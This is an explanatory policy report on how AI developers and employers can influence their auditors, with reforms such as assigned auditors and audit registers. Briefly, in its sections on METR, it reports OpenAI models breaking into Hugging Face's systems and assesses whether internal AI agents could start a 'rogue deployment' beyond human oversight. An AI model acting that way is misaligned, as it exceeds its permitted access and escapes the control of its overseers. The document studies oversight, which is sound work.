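Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an organisation that promotes independent evaluation. Adan and colleagues summarise what AEF-1 requires:

- **Access:** evaluators can at least put their own questions to the model without a fixed limit on the kind of question, and ideally can study its inner workings.
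- **Resources:** they have enough time and computing power to explore, and to follow up on what they find.
- **Analytic autonomy:** they decide what to examine, which methods to use and how to present the results.
- **Transparency:** they disclose their methods.

Transluce's pilot partly meets these conditions. OpenAI pays for the computing, and Transluce has editorial control over its report. But OpenAI decides whether to grant more access, and Transluce cannot present its results on internal models. Six weeks may be enough to judge a selection of tests, but probably not everything OpenAI does to check its models.

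AEF-1 is for judging an evaluation that someone has already arranged. Adan and colleagues point out that it presupposes an evaluator with enough access to be worth assessing. A developer could meet all four of its conditions with one evaluator and refuse access to all others.

Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, propose stricter terms for embedded assessments. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. If evaluators asked for more access, the developer would have to provide it or give a specific reason for refusing. The work would be continuous, because a model or a safeguard can change soon after a short visit ends.

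They also want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months and to keep editorial control. The developer would see each report first and could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. Evaluators would state whether the redactions mattered to their conclusions, and would take serious unresolved concerns to the developer's board or a similar body. The developer would then have to publish which recommendations it planned to adopt.

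The new agreements already contain several of these terms, including the right to disclose important redactions. They differ most from the proposal on duration and access, since Transluce and Apollo have fixed periods and limited scopes. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge developers' concern that evaluators inside a company may come across trade secrets by accident, so the proposal lets developers vet evaluators, supervise their work and require them to wait before taking certain other jobs.

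### Who makes the four choices?

Frontier AI evaluations involve the same four choices that New York employers have (scope, evaluator, measurement and publication), and developers have the most control over the first two. An employer can avoid an audit by deciding that the law does not cover its tool, while a developer can usually avoid one by not inviting an evaluator. From 2028, however, Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers.

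Evaluators of frontier AI models have more freedom than hiring auditors in how they measure, because there is no agreed formula. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught their models to do well on those tests. Two honest evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and that is when shopping for an evaluator would help a developer most.

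An employer that withholds a hiring audit hides the whole result, whereas under the newest frontier agreements the evaluator publishes the result and the developer can remove some of the evidence behind it. The table covers frontier evaluations that a developer commissions or invites.

| Choice | Hiring audits under LL 144 | Frontier model evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The employer decides whether the law covers its tool. | The developer decides which models, records and staff the evaluator can see. The evaluator may set its own priorities within those limits. |
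| Evaluator | The employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor. | The developer chooses whom to admit. It may pay them, or donors or taxpayers may do so. |
| Measurement | The city sets the formula. The client and auditor choose the data. | The evaluator chooses most of its methods. The developer controls much of the data and often the time available. |
| Publication | The employer must post a summary of the latest audit, but can withhold it if it is willing to risk a fine. | Under the newest agreements, the evaluator publishes and the developer can redact. Under some older ones, the developer could block publication. |

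## Do the same pressures distort frontier model evaluations?

They do to some extent. Meta and other AI companies privately tested many versions of their models on a popular leaderboard and chose which scores to publish. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with AI companies affected some of its decisions as an evaluator. But it has published critical reviews of Anthropic's safety claims, and Anthropic later gave it more access. There appears to be no documented case of a developer replacing an evaluator to get a better result, although outsiders would be unlikely to hear of one.

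### The critics' case

Critics of the current system argue that developers can choose evaluators they get on with, limit what those evaluators examine, give them little time and control what they publish. A developer doesn't have to invite a troublesome evaluator back. Both sides know this, so evaluators may soften their reports without being asked.

In September, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) made a detailed version of this argument in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, after Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Gyges points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with similar ties would probably have to withdraw.

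Gyges also doubts METR's financial independence. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens that Gyges values at millions of dollars. It also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

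METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so Gyges thinks METR could not keep track of what the company does even if it were completely independent. METR also has no legal right to be inside the company, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

A small staff makes an evaluation less complete, but not necessarily more favourable. Social ties could make evaluators go easy on people they know, or help them get franker answers. The chain of grants matters only if donors would punish METR for criticising Anthropic, which is speculative. Anthropic's control over access is a more serious problem because METR cannot do this kind of work without access.

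These are reasons to expect lenient evaluations, but finding out whether developers have distorted any results requires looking at what they and their evaluators published.

### Picking the best of 27 models

The best-measured example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by popularity. A user enters a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site's operators turn millions of votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating. By 2025, companies and journalists were treating the ranking as a standard way to compare models.

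*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that a few companies could enter several unnamed versions of a model, see how each scored and publish only the one they preferred. It counted 27 private versions entered between January and March 2025 by Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 by Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The study found no private versions from university laboratories.

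To measure how much this could help, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies was due to chance, since each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points. A company that can choose among several such scores will tend to publish a lucky one. If the margins are 95 percent intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the expected gain from luck alone is as follows.

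| Identical copies tested | Average gain from publishing the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 17 points |
| 27 | 22 points |

A model with a 22-point advantage would win about 53 percent of votes against an otherwise equal model. That is a small difference in quality, but it can move the model several places up a crowded ranking.

Companies normally test versions that really differ, so their best score can be further above the average. The size of that gain is less certain. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. These figures cannot both be right for the same set-up, because testing more versions should increase the gain. But there is clearly a gain, since the best of several noisy scores is on average higher than a single score.

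Part of the gain may also be legitimate. If a company tests ten versions and releases the one that people like best, its users benefit. The public score is misleading to the extent that it reflects luck, or if the company releases a different version. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high score for a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, but released a different version.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, said the paper contained factual errors. It replied that it had publicly described its policy on private testing, that any provider could submit more models, and that it made little sense to publish scores for models the public could not use. This reply addresses the charge of favouritism better than the problem of selection. If every company could test 27 versions, the competition would be fairer, but the published scores would still be the best of many.

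Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the study after suspecting the site was showing one of Cohere's models too rarely, and they disclosed this in the paper. The conflict of interest matters little for the test with identical copies, because another company could repeat it.

This is strong evidence of selective publication, but not of audit shopping, because the companies all used the same evaluator and varied the model. The evidence also concerns the models' popularity, which affects sales, rather than their safety. A developer could do the same with a safety test by trying several versions of a model and reporting the one that misbehaved least. Singh and colleagues did not investigate whether any developer had done this.

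### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

A developer can also pay for a test without the public knowing. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult, original mathematics problems. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25 percent of them, compared with less than 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed around the same time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems for it had not known about the funding.

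Epoch AI said in January 2025 that its contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and that it should have pushed harder to be open with its contributors. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on them.

Access to a test's data can give a developer a large advantage. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. It improved much less on other tasks, so the test had become a poor guide to the model's general ability, even though it was no more lenient.

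After the dispute, Epoch AI published details of what OpenAI owned and could see, and withheld the solutions to 50 problems. If a model does much worse on those than on the rest, its developer may have trained on the shared solutions. With only 50 problems, though, a model that normally solves a quarter of them could easily score 10 percentage points higher or lower by chance.

Epoch AI ran its own test of the public version of o3 on FrontierMath in April 2025 and got a score of about 10 percent. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December 2024, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power and a different selection of problems. But for several weeks after FrontierMath's release in November 2024, the public did not know that OpenAI, whose models the benchmark would test, had paid for it.

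### METR's critical reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic is the best public record of what happens when an evaluator criticises a developer that controls its access. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which was published in May and drew on non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

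METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report. Each has an appendix explaining how the two versions differ, so readers can check whether METR softened its criticism.

Anthropic kept working with METR. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of Anthropic's next risk report, from August. They examined its claim of a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

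Anthropic did not veto METR's review, and METR made only minor changes to the wording and methodology in response to the company's feedback. A company that tolerated only favourable reviews would probably have vetoed this one.

But the same review shows how a developer's control over information can mislead the public. Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its risk report. After seeing them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whatever Anthropic's reason for withholding the examples, the public report alone gave too favourable an impression of the monitoring. METR could warn readers because it had seen the fuller version.

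METR's review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues called it "relatively lightweight" because they relied only on Anthropic's internal report and could not look for problems that Anthropic had missed or left out of it.

METR had wider access for its next review, November's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for models that existed in mid-July. But METR thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set.

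The redactions were harder to compensate for in the longer assessment that METR published the same day. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers would have lost little by relying on METR's description of a single clear number, but other experts might have interpreted this evidence differently if they had seen it.

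This record is evidence against the simplest version of the critics' argument, in which a developer drops an evaluator after a bad review. However, in both reviews of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion and criticised its reasoning or its safeguards. METR may have agreed because the conclusion was correct, but the relationship would face a harder test if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use and Anthropic wanted to keep using it.

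### What METR left out of a report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* contains more direct evidence of pressure, from the evaluator itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but not one that would be very hard to stop.

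This result was unflattering, and none of the four companies had the right to approve the report. But each could remove or anonymise non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the removal was highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting details therefore disappeared without any note to readers. Companies could also leave the project silently before approving the use of their information.

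METR acknowledged that its dependence on strong working relationships with companies affected its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because it could not firmly defend them and did not consider them especially relevant to the main assessment.

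Many careful writers would leave out a weak and marginal claim about anyone, so that last decision may have done little harm. It would be more worrying if METR would have included a flattering claim that was just as weak and marginal. If an evaluator demands stronger evidence for criticism than for praise, its report will be too favourable even if every sentence in it is true.

The lack of comparisons also protects companies. Suppose three developers monitor almost everything their AI agents do and a fourth monitors very little. A report that describes only the industry as a whole would not show customers or regulators which developer to worry about.

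METR stands by its conclusions and has said that future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure. Its account shows that a developer can influence an evaluator without paying it, threatening it or approving its report. The account does not show that this influence changed the main result, and METR was not required to disclose the influence. Evaluators that disclose less about their working relationships may face as much pressure or more.

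### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on a developer's employees to explain what the documents mean and where to look. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 raised the question of how freely such employees can talk.

The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation. Wang managed programmes on the safety team.

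OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company called this a breach of trust and denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct with several violations but did not disclose the details. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

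Korbak gave a different account. OpenAI had told Korbak, verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still working out its internal policies as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they stood.

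The other two cases seem to have less to do with METR. OpenAI told Wang that the problem was access to an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had failed to remove it when Wang asked. Wang then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and said senior people at OpenAI had supported the work. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

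The public evidence is not enough to determine which account is right. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, and the researchers have an obvious interest in defending their conduct. Both accounts of Korbak's dismissal could be partly true if Korbak, in good faith, shared information with METR that OpenAI considered off limits.

Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, naming it in November as one of its four embedded assessors. It is unknown whether the dismissals affected the terms of access.

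OpenAI dismissed its own employee and kept the evaluator, so even on Korbak's account this was not audit shopping. But the dismissal could still affect future evaluations. An engineer who thinks talking to METR could get them fired will probably volunteer less, and an evaluator has no way to know how much it wasn't told.

### How well the comparison with hiring audits holds

Developers and New York employers have similar opportunities to influence their assessors, but their incentives and the evidence they leave behind differ.

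Evaluators and hiring auditors both want to be asked back. Anthropic worked with METR on several reviews in the year to October 2026, when METR was tentatively planning another assessment of several companies. Repeat work brings an auditor under New York City's LL 144 another fee, and it gives an evaluator that refuses payment access to models and information it cannot get anywhere else. Refusing payment therefore removes one reason to please the developer, but the need for access could be just as strong a reason for an organisation whose whole purpose is to study these systems.

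Outsiders also have no list of the assessments started in either field. If a company had joined METR's spring project and left halfway through, readers would have seen only the companies that stayed. Similarly, nobody can count the bias audits that employers commissioned but did not post.

Developers have few interchangeable evaluators to choose from, because evaluators of frontier models specialise. Gerchick and colleagues found 11 auditors of hiring tools, any of which could presumably calculate an impact ratio. Anthropic and OpenAI have together named at least six outside evaluators, not counting government institutes, but a developer unhappy with METR's view of misalignment could not simply send the same work to SecureBio, which studies biological risks. This lack of substitutes limits shopping and gives the established evaluators some power to insist on better terms.

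That could change as more organisations enter the field. New organisations will need to build reputations and may accept narrower terms to get their first invitation from a large developer.

Public attention is a stronger check on developers than on employers. The OpenAI dismissals were national news within days, and METR's reports attract close readers, including critics such as Gyges. Few people would notice if a clothing retailer changed its bias auditor. But attention helps only when there is a visible event, and journalists can write about a critical report or a dismissal more easily than about a developer's decision not to contact an evaluator.

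A bad result can also benefit a model's developer, whereas a bad hiring audit almost never benefits an employer. No employer would advertise an impact ratio of 0.6. But if an evaluator finds that a model can automate research or break into computer systems, customers and investors may take that as proof of its power. METR's suggestion that Anthropic's models had passed an early-warning threshold for automated research is a safety warning and, to some investors, good news about the product. A developer might therefore publish alarming results about a model's abilities for commercial reasons, so publishing them is weak evidence that it would publish all bad news. Publishing findings that a model deceives its users or that its safeguards fail is stronger evidence, because those findings have less commercial value.

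The lack of an agreed measure makes leniency harder to detect in frontier model evaluations. In a hiring audit, anyone with the published counts can recalculate an impact ratio and find an auditor's mistake. Cotra points out that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could clearly confirm or refute, and worries that talk of "auditing" them is premature. If one evaluator calls a risk low and another calls it moderate, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the first was lenient or the second too cautious.

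### Has a developer ever replaced an evaluator to get a better result?

There appears to be no documented case of audit shopping in frontier model evaluations. The nearest examples each lack some element of it. Companies on Chatbot Arena chose among scores from a single evaluator, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath without replacing another test, and Anthropic kept METR after a critical review.

This absence is only weak evidence that it has never happened. A developer that wanted a friendlier evaluator could let an agreement expire, decline to start a new one or invite another evaluator for the next model, and each would look like an ordinary business decision. Confidentiality terms could stop the former evaluator from explaining what happened, and the evaluator might stay silent anyway in the hope of being invited back.

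Suppose outsiders would learn of one in every 20 such replacements. The chance of their having heard of none would be 86 percent if there had been three, 60 percent if there had been 10, and 36 percent if there had been 20. The lack of a known case is therefore evidence against a very common practice, but it would hardly help us tell a rare practice from one that never happens.

The absence of complaints about developers dropping evaluators after critical reports is stronger evidence for some evaluators than for others. METR has publicly described its own compromises and has negotiated the right to disclose redactions, so it would probably find a way to let people know if this happened to it. A consulting firm that evaluates models for a fee has more to lose by complaining about a client.

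Developers may also have little need to replace an evaluator. They can narrow the evaluator's scope or withhold a document, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access may soften its criticism without being asked. The best evidence of this milder influence is METR's account of its report on the four companies, none of which changed its evaluator.

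## Which rules would limit audit shopping and selective publication?

Every AI audit law that US states had passed by December 2026 let the audited company choose its auditor. Illinois and California have set new standards for auditors of AI systems, but the company can still pick and pay its auditor. Some proposals would end that arrangement. Other, cheaper rules would let the company keep choosing its auditor but make that choice harder to misuse.

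### Covering tools by what they do

New York City's Local Law 144 applies only if an employer gives a tool's output enough weight. A city could instead cover any software that scores, ranks or filters applicants, however recruiters use the results. Two firms that leased the same résumé-scoring program would then have the same duty, and outsiders could often tell from a vendor's product description whether the law applied.

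This would require more audits, including some of tools that hardly affect anyone's chances. An employer that hires five people a year might pay for ratios that mean almost nothing, so the law would need a minimum number of applicants. Vendors might also relabel their products to avoid audits. Software that "organises" applications by putting the strongest at the top is still ranking them, so a regulator would need the power to classify software by what it does.

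A city could also make employers that claim an exemption file a short statement naming the tool and explaining why the law does not cover it. The Cornell researchers had no count of employers that use such tools and consider themselves exempt. These statements would take little effort to file and would partly fill that gap.

Kalkar and colleagues would make the duty to get an outside assessment depend on how a company uses an AI model. If a company used the same model to screen job applicants and to draft emails, only the screening might need an assessment. Legislators would set the criteria, such as how severe and reversible the harm could be. But if companies decided for themselves whether they met those criteria, the rule would have the same problem as New York's.

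Laws on frontier models mostly use numerical thresholds, which are harder to dispute. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and requires audits of developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The outside assessments in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would apply only to developers with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *HR9925*.

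A developer with annual revenue of $1 billion and annual AI spending of $2 billion would therefore need an audit in Illinois but no federal assessment. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, notes that the federal bill would also override state laws that impose new auditing duties on developers, so this developer might not need any audit.

Scope also includes what the auditor has to check. In Illinois, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows a safety framework that the developer wrote. The law lists ten subjects the framework must address, but the developer sets its own danger thresholds and can pass more easily by promising less. Under the federal bill, outside verifiers would judge whether a framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill. That is a better test, but honest experts will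 disagree about it more often, which gives a developer more to gain from shopping around.

### Limiting who can be an auditor

The mildest rule on the choice of auditor makes clients choose from an approved list. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out AI audits that companies need in order to comply with California law. The law's text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from auditing their own work or clients in which they have an interest that would impair their independence. They also cannot assign anyone who, in the past year, had a responsible job at the client in the area being audited.

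Earlier drafts of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so they could start negotiating for one the day after signing the report.

The register would cost an estimated $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analyzed an earlier version of the bill. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year, which could drive out small firms.

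The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of the bill. Its representative, Laura Bennett, told legislators that the bill was premature because no objective standards exist for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal, a site that reports on public meetings. She said a register without such standards would lead to audits of questionable quality. Experience in other industries partly supports this objection, since official approval did little in Gujarat while nobody checked the auditors' reports.

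California's agency can investigate a registered auditor after receiving a complaint. A client is unlikely to complain that its auditor was too lenient, so most useful complaints would have to come from the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation. The most helpful clause may be the one that requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years, because an unfavourable report would remain in the auditor's files even if the client threw its copy away.

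### Assigning and paying auditors through a fund

A stronger rule would have someone other than the client assign the auditor. The best evidence is the Gujarat experiment, where random assignment, a central fund and repeat measurements together removed most false reports. Random assignment would suit hiring audits better than frontier evaluations, because an evaluator can't be chosen at random if only one organisation can properly assess a certain risk.

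Kalkar and colleagues propose selection by committee instead. Their system would work in this order:

- A law makes companies pay fees into a fund in advance, on a sliding scale.
- Licensed evaluators bid for each job by submitting a detailed plan of the tests.
- A committee whose members serve fixed terms rules out bids that are technically weak or insecure, and only then compares prices.
- The company can object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but cannot pick another.
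- The fund pays as the evaluator completes each stage, and the amount does not depend on what the evaluator finds.

The last rule applies in both directions. An evaluator that earned more for each failure it found would have a reason to exaggerate.

Similar arrangements exist elsewhere. Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees that fund the government's review of their products, and public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors. Voluntary funding is less secure. Meta set up a $130 million trust to pay for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts, but the board still depends on the company to add money to the trust.

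A voluntary fund could start sooner. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pool money for assessments, beginning with a contribution arranged by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Evaluators would then no longer depend on a single developer's fee, but they would still depend on the industry's willingness to contribute.

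The compulsory version needs several institutions that do not yet exist, including a licensing body, a fund administrator and an arbitration authority. Any of them could become slow, political or too close to established evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, and those organisations might gain from a compulsory market. However, their plan would bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess.

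Assigning evaluators also leaves the developer in control of its documents, staff and models, so it could give an evaluator it did not want slow answers and incomplete files. Kalkar and colleagues would have the arbitration authority issue binding decisions on access disputes. They would also make "insufficient evidence" an official result, so that a developer could not pass because information was missing.

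### Standard terms and notice of changes

A less drastic approach is to let developers choose their auditors but try to make the choice matter less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement, mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

Requiring all evaluators to work on the same terms would prevent developers from choosing one for its easier terms. Without such a rule, if one evaluator insists on six weeks, access to internal models and the right to publish, a developer can instead hire a newer one that accepts two weeks and a veto over publication. The rule would help most if new evaluators enter the market and compete by asking for less. Developers could still pick an evaluator known for lenient judgement, and terms that suit a study of biological risks may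 not suit a review of a company's security.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four "assurance levels" to show how much an auditor relied on the company's word. They place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two infeasible for now. Readers could then distinguish a favourable report at level one from the same verdict at level two, where the auditor has more access and trusts the company less. Several of the paper's many contributors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would have to meet these standards but could also gain business from them.

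Governments could also require clients to announce when they change auditors and why. US public companies already have to report a change of accountant within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the old one. A similar rule for AI audits would cost almost nothing. It would expose a developer that dropped METR after a bad review, but not an employer that chose a lenient auditor at the start and kept it. The former auditor should be free to give its own account of the change, because the client will otherwise cite cost or scheduling.

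### Competition between verifiers

Many US proposals rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and the policy writer Dean Ball, who calls it "private governance". The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

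In these designs, the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a low risk of a catastrophic accident, and licenses private bodies to decide how to test for them. Developers then buy testing from these bodies. Supporters argue that legislators understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that rules written into law would soon become outdated. Verifiers that compete for business have a reason to keep improving their methods. Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers.

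Some laws require AI companies to publish safety plans, but no one verifies that the companies follow them. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball also compares this to requiring Walmart to publish its finances when no auditors exist, so the public could not tell whether the numbers were right.

AI Frontiers accepts much of this but objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. A verifier can win customers by being cheaper, faster or more expert, but also by being easier to satisfy. Research on credit ratings partly supports this objection, because competition among rating agencies often made ratings more generous.

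Supporters can reply that rating agencies faced weak oversight, whereas a government could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but this works only if the government can recognise leniency. If a verifier approves a framework and nothing goes wrong for five years, the verifier may have been right or lucky, and regulators who license private bodies because they lack expertise may struggle to tell which. Repeating some of the assessments would help. So would having the fund that Kalkar and colleagues describe choose among competing verifiers, because verifiers would then compete to offer whatever the fund valued instead of what developers wanted.

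### Making insurers bear the risk

AI Frontiers' alternative is to require developers to carry liability insurance. A verifier that wrongly certifies a dangerous model may lose some reputation, but an insurer that makes the same mistake has to pay for the damage. If a careless assessment misses a fault that raises the annual chance of a $1 billion claim from 1 to 2 percent, the insurer loses an average of $10 million a year. It therefore has good reason to pay for a thorough assessment.

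Insurers may also care about harms that a single customer ignores. A blog post by the Institute for Law and AI gives the example of fire. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, which does not benefit its owner but does benefit a company that insures the whole street.

Insurers first have to know the risk, but CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers that cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS notes that even then insurers could price the risk but had few ways to make customers reduce it.

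According to a post by the Institute for Law and AI, most companies did not have to report cyberattacks and kept them quiet, so insurers could not tell how often attacks happened or what they cost. The same could happen with AI accidents. Illinois will require frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the reports are exempt from public records requests and the state will publish only anonymised totals.

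Developers might also shop for lenient insurers. An insurer with low standards can charge less and still make money for years if disasters are rare, but when one comes, the claim may exceed the insurer's assets. Insurance also works poorly where victims seldom sue. A rejected applicant who never learns that a tool scored women lower will not make a claim, and an insurer that expects no claims has little reason to examine the tool. Insurance is therefore a much weaker remedy for hiring audits than for accidents that everyone would notice.

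### Settling the method before anyone sees the result

Fixed rules on measurement leave a client less to gain from choosing one auditor over another. LL 144 already sets the formula. DCWP could also require every audit to include all applicants from the previous calendar year, show results at the employer's real cut-off as well as the median, and state how many applicants of unknown race or sex advanced. Most of these requirements would add little to the cost of an audit, because the employer or vendor already has the records.

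However, a flaw in a fixed method affects everyone who uses it. The median, for example, is the wrong cutoff for employers that advance only a few applicants. Developers can also tailor a system to a fixed method. If they know exactly which questions a safety test contains, they can train a model to answer those questions, and the test will then show little about how the model behaves elsewhere. For frontier models, Kalkar and colleagues suggest fixing only the measurements that experts already know how to make, and adding others as the science improves.

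Where a fixed method isn't possible, evaluators can write down their plan first. Kalkar and colleagues propose that, before testing, an evaluator record the exact version of the system, the question, the methods and the evidence it needs. The evaluator could change the plan later but would have to explain why, and its report would separate the planned tests from anything it tried afterwards.

Employers could be required to register audits in advance, as medical researchers register trials before they have any results. But an employer often has its hiring results already and could register a plan to audit its best quarter. To prevent this, employers would have to register the audit period before it starts, for instance by declaring in December 2026 that the audit will cover all of 2027.

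Developers can also select for a favorable audit by testing versions of a model privately before they invite an outside evaluator. Some private testing is desirable because developers should find and fix faults. A registered audit plan would still stop an evaluator from running ten tests and reporting six, but it would not reveal how many versions of the model the developer tried and discarded.

### Repeating some of the audits

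Back-checks like those in Gujarat put auditors at more risk than clients. If a regulator repeats a random 20 percent of audits, a client with one false audit has a 20 percent chance of being checked. If an auditor files ten false reports a year, the regulator has an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of checking at least one.

Kalkar and colleagues would have the licensing body review a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, evaluations that are especially important, and those that attract credible complaints. Serious or repeated faults would stop the evaluator from getting new work. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the US accounting oversight board. It would have government-approved standards and could withdraw accreditation.

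A second auditor can easily repeat the arithmetic of a hiring audit, but it will reach the same wrong answer if it receives the same incomplete records. The regulator would therefore need to get the data directly from the vendor, at least sometimes. Checking an evaluation of a frontier model is much harder, because a second team needs access to secret models and the same rare expertise. By the time that team starts, the developer may have changed the model. Keeping the original transcripts and a copy of the tested version would allow at least a partial check.

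### A public record of every audit

A central repository is the simplest remedy for scattered audits. Employers would send their results to DCWP in a standard format, and anyone could search them. Researchers could download in minutes what took Gerchick and colleagues hundreds of hours to collect. Employers could no longer erase last year's figures by posting new ones at the same web address.

A repository contains only the audits that clients submit, so an employer could still withhold a bad one. The registration that Gerchick and colleagues propose would make this easier to detect, but an employer could still pay for two audits and register only the better one.

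To catch that, auditors would have to register each audit on the day they were hired. The entry need only name the client, the tool, the period and the auditor. The auditor would later add the result or the reason the work stopped. In the earlier example, where clients posted only 35 of 100 audits, readers would also see 65 entries without a published result and would know to be cautious.

The duty to register audits should fall on auditors because there are far fewer of them than employers. An auditor could also lose its business if caught hiding an audit. The register should be cheap to run, since each entry takes a few minutes and nobody has to judge its quality.

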